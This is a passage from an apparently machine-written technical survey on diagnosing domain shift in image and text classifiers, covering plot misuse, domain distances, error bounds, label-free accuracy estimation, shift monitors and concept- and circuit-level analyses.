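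Jeon and colleagues nevertheless consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, citing an experiment by Xia and colleagues in which people found outliers best with these methods. Both findings could be right, since a point just outside a cluster is a different kind of outlier from one far from all the data. A safer way to find webcam pictures unlike any shop photograph is to measure each one's distance to its nearest shop photograph in the original representation.

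The same representations may also look more or less separated depending on the perplexity the analyst chooses. With about 26 webcam pictures per class, a typical webcam bike has only 25 possible neighbours of its own class and domain. These are enough at a perplexity of 10. At a perplexity of 50, the algorithm has to include shop photographs or other objects as neighbours, which pulls the bikes towards them on the page.

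### Gaps and prediction errors

Even a perfectly accurate plot might not show which differences cause errors. Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image, u and v, and the classifier labels an image "bike" whenever v is above zero. In shop photographs, u ranges from −10 to 10, while v is 0.1 for bikes and −0.1 for everything else.

If every webcam picture has 50 added to u and v stays the same, the domains form two clusters far apart, but the classifier's answers don't change. If v is lowered by 0.2 and u stays the same, the classifier misses every webcam bike. In this second case, a plot with the same scale on both axes would show the two sets of points almost on top of each other, because the shift is only 1% of the range of u.

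In *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues used a system called DriftVis to follow 7,926 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, while a classifier sorted them into ten topics. They first trained the classifier on papers from 2000 to 2003, and its initial accuracy was 0.75.

By 2007, three new clusters had appeared in the plot, but accuracy on the papers from 2004 to 2007 was still 0.73, and updating the model only raised it to 0.75. By 2015, no further cluster had formed, yet accuracy had fallen to 0.58, and an update raised it to 0.74. The system's numerical measure of shift was almost the same in both years, at 0.15 and 0.14. As with the census and forest-cover data, the size of the shift did not indicate how much it harmed accuracy, and here neither did the number of new clusters.

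### Tools for drift and unfamiliar data

DriftVis monitors data that arrive over time and plots input features, such as word frequencies or temperatures, rather than a network's representations. Yang and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the stream, but the system detects only changes in the inputs. A line chart shows the drift degree, a number based on average distances between new and training data. When the drift degree rises, the analyst uses a scatterplot to see where the new points are.

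An ordinary t-SNE plot would change its layout with every new batch, so Yang and colleagues add two penalties that keep earlier points and the shapes of existing groups roughly in place. They also shrink the distances within each group before running t-SNE, which reduces clutter but makes the groups look more distinct than they are in the data.

A second view shows changes in density. It divides the plot into cells, calculates the share of each of two batches that falls in each cell, and subtracts one share from the other. Cells that hold a larger share of the newer batch than of the older one are red, and cells that hold a smaller share are blue. This view revealed the change in 2015, when three regions of an existing cluster had become denser, one of them with papers on deep neural networks.

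On two artificial streams with 99 shifts each, the drift degree promptly detected an average of 97.9 shifts when they changed the mean of the data and 77.5 when they changed the variance. The best of three earlier methods detected 75.5 and 75.7, respectively. This is good evidence for the alarm, but the test did not evaluate the scatterplot because no analyst took part.

Evidence for the scatterplot comes from the NeurIPS study and a weather study, in which a meteorologist updated a model that predicted rain from eight daily measurements. She started with data from the summer of 1949 and added training data when the plot showed new conditions. Over five years of test data, her final model's yearly accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for her version after the first year. She had also trained the final version on more data, and Yang and colleagues do not compare her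 choices with automatic retraining on the same number of labels, so it is unclear how much the plot helped.

OoDAnalyzer, a tool for images, replaces the scatterplot with a grid. According to *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), it combines several detectors, which use both high-level and low-level features, to find out-of-distribution images, those the training data do not cover well. It then displays these images in context on the grid. A layout algorithm based on nearest neighbours redraws the grid quickly. The algorithm was inspired by Hall's theorem, which gives the condition under which every item in one set can have its own partner in another.

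A grid makes individual images easy to inspect, so an analyst may notice a cause of domain shift, such as a dark background, that a scatter plot would hide. It also has no gaps to misread. However, a regular grid cannot show how dense a region is or how far an unusual image is from the rest.

Text is harder to take in at a glance. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepLens, a tool for identifying the kinds of unfamiliar text a language classifier has been given. It scores each text as 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability and flags those above a threshold, so it misses texts that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence.

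DeepLens then takes the classifier's internal features for each flagged text, reduces them to 128 numbers with PCA, and groups the texts with a clustering algorithm. The scatterplot uses the first three principal components for position and colour for the cluster. The algorithm finds the clusters in 128 dimensions, so they do not depend on how the plot looks. A word cloud shows the ten most frequent words in each cluster, and the analyst can compare flagged texts with familiar ones side by side.

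Song and colleagues tested DeepLens with 24 programmers. Each spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked the cluster view and the highlighting of important words. The four tasks in the study used known mixtures of data, such as a topic classifier trained on four kinds of Wikipedia article and tested on ten others. Participants correctly identified an average of 3.54 kinds of unfamiliar text with the full tool, compared with 1.25 with the reduced version. With the full tool, they also reported fewer incorrect kinds (0.52 against 1.64) and rated their confidence higher (6.17 against 5.04 out of 7).

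The study is stronger evidence than a case study because the researchers knew the right answers and had a comparison condition. However, it does not isolate the scatterplot's effect. Of the 24 participants, 19 began with the keywords, so a plain list of clusters with their keywords might have worked nearly as well. The highlighted words also come from a general language model without fine-tuning, rather than from the classifier under study, so they summarise a text but do not explain the classifier's answer. Participants also did not have to determine which kinds of text the classifier got wrong.

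Comparing unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones seems useful for images too. Song and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues in which sixty machine-learning users often made this comparison to work out what was unusual about an input. Interviews for OoDAnalyzer had found that it helped to compare images with the same predicted label. For example, an analyst can view a webcam picture labelled "phone" beside shop photographs with that label and look for what they have in common.

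Another approach is to start from the model's errors. ESCAPE, a system by Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), helps the analyst test whether a visual pattern, such as grass that the model associates with dogs, explains them. The analyst avoids spending time on domain differences that do no harm, but needs labels to find the misclassified images.

### Misuse and remedies

In a critique of t-SNE and UMAP first released in 2025, Jeon and colleagues divide the uses of two-dimensional plots into seven tasks. They consider the two methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, class separation or cluster density. PCA and MDS are better for these four tasks. t-SNE and UMAP are therefore poor choices for judging how far apart the source and target domains are.

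A review of 136 visual-analytics papers that used dimensionality reduction found that 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and that 44% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. Misuse was common for tasks that needed accurate distances. Reliance on t-SNE and UMAP may be less widespread in other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business.

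The review counts a paper as misusing a method when the method does not suit the paper's task, regardless of the settings used, which almost none of the papers reported. It does not check whether the papers' conclusions were false, so its count does not show how often misuse led to an error. A paper that inferred a distance from a t-SNE plot, for example, may still have been right.

Analysts may also bias a plot when they choose its settings. Of 12 practitioners interviewed, eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, usually with well-separated groups. Doing this with source and target data may create the gap that the plot is supposed to test for.

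Jeon and colleagues recommend identifying the task first, then choosing a method and a quality measure that suit it, and tuning the settings to improve that measure rather than the plot's appearance. Some newer methods may also help, such as densMAP, which modifies UMAP to preserve density better.

They also advise marking the points that the plot places badly. One way is to count how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the original representation are still among its ten nearest in the plot. If only three are, the image's plotted position is unreliable. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2020) is an interactive tool that shows how well a t-SNE plot preserves distances and neighbourhoods. It also shows the original densities and the effect of the settings.

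Neighbour counts cannot detect when a plot exaggerates the gap between domains. Adding a constant to every squared distance preserves the order of the distances, so each image keeps the same neighbours and the count stays the same. Repeating t-SNE at several perplexities would not help either, because Bergam and colleagues' result holds for all of them. Detecting the exaggeration requires comparing distances within and between domains in the original representation, for example with a silhouette score.

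Comparing several plots still helps detect other problems. A separate cluster that appears at one perplexity and vanishes at the next may be an artefact of the setting. A PCA plot beside the t-SNE plot can reveal distant outliers that t-SNE has placed closer to the other points.

None of these checks shows whether the model fails on the inputs in an island. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to confirm by experiment anything they learn from a UMAP plot. For an island of webcam pictures, the simplest experiment is to label a random sample and measure the model's accuracy on it. With 50 labels, the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 40% accuracy from 80%.

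## Measuring the distance between domains in a model's features

A plot can exaggerate or hide the gap between two domains, so analysts also measure the gap in the original representation. They would like to use this measurement to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data. This is difficult because, as with concept shift, the features alone do not show which labels go with them.

### The domain-classifier test

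A simple way to measure the gap is to train a classifier to tell the domains apart. The analyst passes the shop photographs and webcam pictures through the source model, takes each image's representation from one layer, and marks it 0 for shop or 1 for webcam. These marks cost nothing, since the analyst knows where each picture came from. A small classifier learns from part of the data, and its error e on the rest gives the proxy A-distance:

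2(1 − 2e).

If the classifier does no better than guessing, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is wrong on 5% of the images, the distance is 2(1 − 0.1) = 1.8. The maximum is 2, when the classifier separates the domains perfectly. The idea comes from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006). In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the classifier is either a linear SVM or a small neural network. Ma and colleagues also use such an SVM to compute domain discriminability, but they use its weights instead of its error.

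The formula assumes equal numbers of images from each domain. With Ma and colleagues' 2,817 shop photographs and 795 webcam pictures, a classifier that labels every image "shop" is wrong 22% of the time, which would give a distance of 1.12 even though it can't tell the domains apart. Averaging the error rates for the two domains (0% and 100%) corrects for the imbalance and gives a distance of 0.

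The distance also depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier misses differences that only a curved boundary would capture, while a very flexible one may overfit a small sample and do badly on the held-out images. Distances are therefore comparable only if they come from the same type of classifier and similar amounts of data. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that the distance also lacks a threshold for calling two datasets similar.

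Two-sample tests check whether the two sets of features could have come from the same distribution. A popular one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a similarity function that is near 1 for close representations and near 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source data, plus the average within the target data, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the squared MMD is 0.5. If the distributions are identical, all three averages should be equal, apart from sampling noise, and the squared MMD should be close to 0. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the analyst compares it with the values obtained by shuffling the domain labels many times.

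Such a test produces a p-value, which measures the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. Suppose a domain classifier has an error of 49% on 100,000 held-out images. This is about six standard errors below 50%, so the domains almost certainly differ, but the proxy A-distance is only 0.04.

### A bound on target error

The main theoretical reason for measuring these distances is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns tasks with two classes and a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given representation. For every classifier in the family,

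target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the datasets grow.

The source error is the classifier's error rate on source data, which the analyst can measure with the source labels. The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from one domain to the other. Each pair of classifiers in the family disagrees on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs. If one pair disagrees on 5% of the shop photographs and 25% of the webcam pictures, and no other pair has a larger difference, d is 2 × 0.20 = 0.4.

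The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier can achieve.

The proof compares the model with this best joint classifier. On source data, the two disagree at most as often as their source error rates combined. Their disagreement rate on target data exceeds the rate on source data by at most ½d. The model's target error is at most the target disagreement rate plus the joint classifier's target error, and combining these inequalities gives the bound.

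With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 28%. If the divergence rises to 1.8, the limit becomes 98%, which is too high to be useful.

The proxy A-distance cannot replace d in this calculation because it is generally too low for the bound to hold. It comes from one imperfectly trained classifier, while d is a maximum over all pairs. Ben-David and colleagues use the proxy only as a rough guide. They trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones and tested them on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the training products were further from clothing by their distance measure. But for books and DVDs, the distance was so large that the bound had no value as a numerical estimate.

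λ is the more serious problem because it depends on how well a classifier does on the target data, which the analyst cannot find out without target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier at all. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise notes that λ generally cannot be estimated without them.

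Researchers usually assume that λ is small. This is reasonable for product reviews, since "excellent" is praise whether the product is a book or a coat. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about image features in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They study detectors for concepts such as "yellow belly", which developers often train on one image collection and use on another. They argue that if the concept means the same thing in both collections, one rule fits both, so λ is negligible and only the divergence matters. They estimate the divergence with a domain classifier. However, their argument holds only if the features keep the information required to apply the rule.

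### Matched features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the two domains' features match perfectly but transfer fails completely. The source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. Giving label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5, and label 0 to everything else, is correct for both domains.

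The representation then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features now fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart, and both the divergence and the MMD are zero. Four inputs show what happens to the labels:

| Domain | Input | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Source | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
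| Target | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A classifier that gives label 1 to features above 0.5 has a source error of zero and a target error of 100%. No other classifier on these features has a lower total error, because any label given to a feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore always add up to 100%.

In the original inputs, the domains differ only by covariate shift, because one rule labels every input correctly. The representation turns this into concept shift by mapping inputs with different labels to the same feature. If the classifiers are intervals, like the rule above, the representation lowers ½d from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds and the bound is still 100%, but all of it has moved from ½d, which the analyst can estimate, to λ, which requires target labels.

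The example is artificial, but training for matched features could produce something like it. In domain-adversarial training, a network learns features that help it label source data but prevent a domain classifier from telling the domains apart. This objective does not stop the network from giving phones in webcam images the same features as calculators in shop images. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related criticism that such objectives are insensitive to the information a representation loses.

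Matching can also reduce accuracy when the classes have different proportions in the two domains. Suppose half of the shop photographs show bikes but 90% of the webcam pictures do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier must label the same share of each as bikes. If it labels every shop photograph correctly, that share is 50%, so it mislabels at least 40% of the webcam pictures. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error that also covers imperfect matching.

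They then applied domain-adversarial training to four transfers among three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, although source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, though the decline may also have had other causes.

Matching does help when the same features imply the same label in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a divergence between the feature distributions, and the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Under this condition the last term is zero, so matching the features while keeping the source error low is enough to keep the target error low. An analyst can test this condition by labelling some webcam pictures and checking whether shop photographs with similar features have the same labels.

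A representation can also transfer well without bringing the domains closer together. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) reports satisfying results on four datasets, but the new features increased the proxy A-distance for spam and reduced it for Reuters news. The increase may have occurred because a richer representation makes both the label and the domain easier to recognise.

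### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelled source data can provide an estimate of target accuracy if the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of source examples that are more common in the target data. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on shop photographs with plain backgrounds and 50% accurate on those with cluttered backgrounds. If 90% of shop photographs have plain backgrounds, the model's overall accuracy on shop photographs is 86%. If 80% of webcam pictures have cluttered backgrounds, the weighted estimate of its accuracy on webcam pictures is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%.

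A domain classifier can supply the weights. If it is well calibrated and was trained on equal numbers of images from each domain, an image with an 80% probability of being a webcam picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The method fails if some target images resemble no source images.

In 2021, Deng and Zheng proposed using feature distances more directly, to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. They made many altered versions of a labelled image set and measured how far each was from the original with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, so they could fit a regression to predict one from the other. The prediction depends on natural shifts affecting the model much as the artificial alterations did.

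A 2022 method, agreement-on-the-line, compares models instead of features. For many pairs of models, the analyst measures how often the two agree on source data and how often they agree on target data. In some cases, plotting target agreement against source agreement gives nearly a straight line, and the models' accuracies follow almost the same line. The analyst can then fit the line to the agreement rates, which require no target labels, and use it to predict target accuracy from source accuracy.

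Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this method and nine others on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order was exactly right, and a negative one means that the method tended to prefer the worse models. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The results below are for agreement-on-the-line, a method that sets a threshold on the model's confidence, and one that measures how far apart the predicted classes are in feature space:

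| Dataset | Main change | Agreement | Confidence | Feature separation | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 9 |
| OfficeHome | Style of image | 0.936 | 0.911 | 0.541 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.273 | 0 |
| CivilComments | Demographic group | 0.818 | 0.806 | −0.850 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.747 | 2 |
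| CheXpert | Demographic group | −0.530 | 0.052 | 0.782 | 1 |

Most methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on most, but many failed on natural shifts. Feature separation was the only effective method on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but it ranked the models for CivilComments, a set of online comments, almost backwards. Without target labels, an analyst can't be sure which of these cases a new dataset resembles.

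Yu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes explain some of the failures. For example, in a dataset of celebrity photographs where most of the blond people are women, models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. The ten methods do not include the proxy A-distance, the MMD or the Fréchet distance, so the benchmark does not test those directly. It also measures how well a method ranks models, which is easier than predicting a model's accuracy.

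Methods that rely on a model's confidence may also get worse as the shift grows. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), as conditions became less like those in training, the proportions of labels a detector predicted moved further from the true proportions, and error estimates based on its average confidence became much less accurate.

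A more cautious approach is to look for the worst plausible case. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) trains a second "check" model to disagree with the first as much as possible on target data while still fitting the source data. If the check model can disagree often, the source data leave many of the target labels undetermined. The check model also predicted which individual answers were wrong. In the transfer from Amazon shop photographs to webcam pictures, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.938 for a model without adaptation. But a high F1 score is easier to get when errors are common. For a model that is 40% accurate, like Ma and colleagues' source model on webcam pictures, marking every answer as wrong would score 0.75.

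*ODD* (2025) refines a later version of this approach by accounting for where the two domains overlap. Its accuracy estimates were closer to the truth on average than the earlier bound's, but a smaller share of them were safe, meaning no higher than the true accuracy.

Feature distances can also flag individual images the model may get wrong, on the assumption that errors are more likely on images far from the training data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on a small image classifier. Distance from the centre of a class identified errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the model's own confidence. Combining distance with confidence and a related measure gave 0.881, which was worse than confidence alone. The test used a single training run and no domain shift, so distance may still be more useful on unfamiliar data.

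### Harmful and harmless shifts

A monitor for a deployed model should raise an alarm when errors increase, not whenever the inputs change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its loss on source data. A two-sample test does not check for this increase in loss, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that monitors that only detect shift are prone to false alarms.

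Feature distances may also miss a shift altogether. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied skin-lesion classifiers whose developers had used domain-adversarial training to make the features of two image collections hard to tell apart. Target images were typically closer to the centres of the training classes than new source images were, with a median squared distance of about 8 to 9, compared with 13 to 14. Using this distance to detect target images gave an AUROC of about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Seven other scores, including nearest-neighbour distances and confidence measures, also averaged below 0.5.

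A classifier trained on the same features to recognise the domain reached 0.72 to 0.81. Adversarial training had therefore left a difference between the collections in a form that the standard scores could not detect. Tran used only one pair of collections, and the target collection was the one that the networks had learned to disguise. The study also measured how well the scores detect the domain, but did not measure how many lesions the networks misclassified.

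Newer monitors try to detect the harm from domain shift directly. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors and monitors that estimate for increases. Like the first model, the second could be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well their detector for tabular models distinguishes harmful shifts from merely novel inputs. On artificial two-dimensional data, they either rotated the boundary between the classes, which causes errors, or moved the inputs along the boundary, which does not. They made the two changes equal in size in feature space. The detector stayed near chance when the harmless movement was small but raised alarms when it was larger. On real data, it was the only detector in the comparison that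 caught harmful shifts on most datasets and also raised no alarm for harmless ones on most. It still gave false alarms on several, which the team considers a realistic limit for a monitor that uses features but no labels.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on where the system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for, but a European sign that appears in only a few training images is within them, and the detector should recognise it. Both signs may be equally far from the training data in feature space, so engineers cannot decide from distance alone whether to restrict where the car drives or collect more images of the sign. The detector may also have failed to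 learn a sign that the training data cover well, in which case it makes errors without any shift for a monitor to detect.

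## Tracing a failure under shift to concepts and circuits

A distance in feature space measures how far webcam pictures are from shop photographs, but doesn't identify which visible patterns account for the gap. An analyst can look for those patterns by comparing the source model's behaviour on the two datasets one concept at a time. The analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, runs both sets of pictures through the model and the autoencoder, and counts how often each latent is active on each set. For example, a latent named "white background" might be active on 90% of the shop photographs and 5% of the webcam pictures.

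If some of the webcam pictures are labeled, the analyst can check whether any of these differences correlate with the model's mistakes. Suppose the model mislabels 70% of the pictures on which a "cluttered desk" latent is active, but only 30% of the others. Clutter may be causing the errors, but the cluttered desks may also be badly lit, and the poor light could be the cause instead.

### Unfamiliar images and familiar concepts

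Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used latents to recognise images unlike a classifier's training data. They studied two classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a grid of patches. PatchSAE, a related tool that also locates latents within an image, helps to compare two models.

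The SAID method trains a separate autoencoder on each of several layers, using only ImageNet pictures. Each autoencoder keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero, instead of applying a sparsity penalty. The transformer's dictionaries had 2,048 latents each, with k set to 128 in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones.

SAID then averages the latents of the training images in each class. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's latents and the average for the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose the average for "dog" is (4, 3, 0) on latents for fur, legs and wheels. An image with (3, 4, 0) has a similarity of 0.96, while one with (0, 3, 4) has 0.36. SAID averages an image's similarities over the layers and flags the image if the result is below a threshold.

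The team first tested semantic shift, meaning pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes. Over eight datasets, SAID's average AUROC on the transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older methods. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, SAID wrongly accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 33.9% for the next best method. On ResNet-50, SAID's average AUROC was only slightly higher than the next best, at 0.896 to 0.893. Results also varied widely between datasets. SAID's AUROC on the transformer was 0.986 for handwritten digits but 0.726 for SSB-Hard, a difficult set of new categories. On ResNet-50, five of the older methods did better than SAID on SSB-Hard.

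SAID also had the highest average AUROC under covariate shift, measured on three altered versions of ImageNet. On every dataset, using several layers worked better than using only the last. Artificially corrupted images stood out most in the earlier layers, while ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, stood out most in the last layer.

To interpret the latents, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the training images that activated each latent most strongly and asked it for a short description. They then tested the descriptions on 200 familiar images from 40 ImageNet classes, 200 images with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. For each image and layer, GPT-5.5 judged whether the descriptions of the most active latents fitted the image. The descriptions fitted familiar images more often than images from either shifted group, and the gap was larger in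 later layers.

Karmacharya and colleagues warn that a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference that arose in an earlier one. For instance, if blur weakens the edge detectors in layer 4, a dog-face latent in layer 10 may respond to the wrong images even though the layers in between work correctly.

The low agreement under semantic shift results partly from the design. The dictionary and its descriptions come from ImageNet, and the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents for every input. A handwritten digit will therefore have "most active" concepts even if none of them fits. The result for covariate shift is more informative, because those images show familiar objects. However, GPT-5.5 also had to recognise the altered images, so its mistakes may account for some of the disagreement.

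The team did not connect agreement to classification errors. Under semantic shift, every answer is wrong because the correct class is not among the options. Under covariate shift, the researchers could have compared agreement on the images the classifier got right with agreement on those it got wrong. If agreement were equally low in both groups, low agreement would indicate domain shift but not failure.

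### Activation profiles of roads and cats

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the overall pattern of activation instead of separate concepts. They used the layer just before the final classifier in two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. For each concept, they averaged the activations of 100 reference images and divided by the total, which gives each neuron's typical share of the activation, Q(k). They computed the shares P(k) for each new image in the same way and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

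Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)).

This is the same kind of sum that t-SNE minimises, and it is zero when the two profiles are identical. For three neurons with a reference profile of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and an image profile of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.27. Doubling all the image's activations would not change the divergence, because each neuron's share would stay the same.

The team built one profile from Indian road scenes, and Turkish road scenes consistently diverged from it more than held-out Indian scenes did. They built a second profile from pictures of sleeping cats, and sleeping and standing cats diverged from it by nearly the same amount. They suggest that the networks respond to differences in vegetation, vehicles and road markings but not to differences in pose.

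The road comparison is less well controlled than the cat comparison. The cats came from a single collection, but the Indian and Turkish scenes came from different public collections, so they may also differ in camera, viewpoint or image processing. Measuring a second collection of Indian roads would show how much of the gap is due to the country.

The team did not report accuracy for either pair, so it did not link either finding to errors. It did examine the networks' predictions for microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. The most common label covered only 12% to 22% of these images, but ImageNet has no correct label for either subject, so the scattered predictions are not errors in the usual sense.

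Ponde and colleagues propose the comparison as a simple check before deployment, but call their findings indicative rather than conclusive. Like a domain classifier, the comparison could flag a harmless difference. It could also miss a harmful one, because a few neurons that determine the choice between two classes may contribute very little to a sum over 2,048 neurons.

### Shared circuits in CLIP

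In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) began with a failure they had already measured. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption have similar representations. It classifies a picture by finding the class description whose representation is most similar to the picture's.

The researchers trained their own CLIP models on photographs and five other styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (simple doodles). In one group of experiments, they withheld 15 of 345 classes from one style but included them in all the others. For example, the training data might include photographs and paintings of lions, and sketches of many other things, but no sketches of lions.

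Accuracy on the withheld classes was 28.1% for sketches and 27.6% for clipart, but only 1.7% for quickdraw. The quickdraw model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, so it had learned something useful about the style. But it could not combine this with what it had learned about the other 15 classes from other styles.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of those for these styles named the style, which could have encouraged the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures. When they trained a new model with neutral captions, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other images in a two-dimensional plot, but accuracy on the withheld classes fell to 0.7%. As in Zhao and colleagues' example, bringing the domains together did not make the labels transfer.

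The team then looked for differences in earlier layers of this new model. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. A doodle and a painting are not the same input, so they used the average representation of each class in each style. A high score then means the classes are arranged similarly in both styles.

They also compared circuits, meaning the neurons and connections that matter most for a computation. They measured a neuron's importance by its indirect effect, which is how much the score for a class changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten steps between zero and the actual activation. For each class in each style, they kept the top 10% of neurons in every layer and linked each one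 to the three earlier neurons that affected it most.

A simple way to compare two circuits is to divide the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either. If each has ten neurons and they share four, the result is 4/16 = 0.25. Kempf and colleagues also used a score that takes the connections into account. It repeatedly relabels each neuron based on its current label and those of its neighbours, then counts how many labels the circuits share. Quickdraw was the least similar to the other styles on all the measures. Its average circuit similarity to them was 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the rest.

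The evidence fits the paper's conclusion that sharing features and circuits is crucial for generalisation, but does not establish it. The indirect effects estimate what would happen if a neuron changed, so they support causal claims about individual neurons. But the link between low sharing and failure depends on one unusual style, doodles. They have little colour, texture or detail, which could make their circuits different and also make new classes hard to recognise.

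Circuit similarity was also almost as low for doodle classes the model had seen (0.218) as for those it had not (0.211), although the model's accuracy was 46.2% on the seen classes and 0.7% on the unseen ones. This is compatible with the team's explanation, because a separate circuit for doodles could work for familiar classes and fail on new ones. But an analyst could not use the similarity score alone to predict which doodles the model would get wrong.

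A direct test would be to train models on the same data with different amounts of sharing and check whether accuracy on the withheld classes changes. Kempf and colleagues did not run this test, but they ran a similar one for another explanation. Models that had seen some sketches were slightly less accurate on the withheld sketch classes than models that had seen none (28.1% against 30.1%). They suspected that the models had learned to expect every sketch to belong to a class they had seen in sketches.

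When the researchers replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The new sketches came from another dataset, so the classes were not the only difference. But in a further experiment, accuracy generally rose as the researchers removed more of the overlapping classes. This is stronger evidence about a cause than the circuit scores, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on accuracy.

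### Linear probes across two visual styles

A concept may also remain in a representation while the direction that encodes it changes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* with artificial scenes of four people and two animals. They drew 10,000 pictures in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. The same set of numbers controls the layout in both styles, so the true positions are known exactly.

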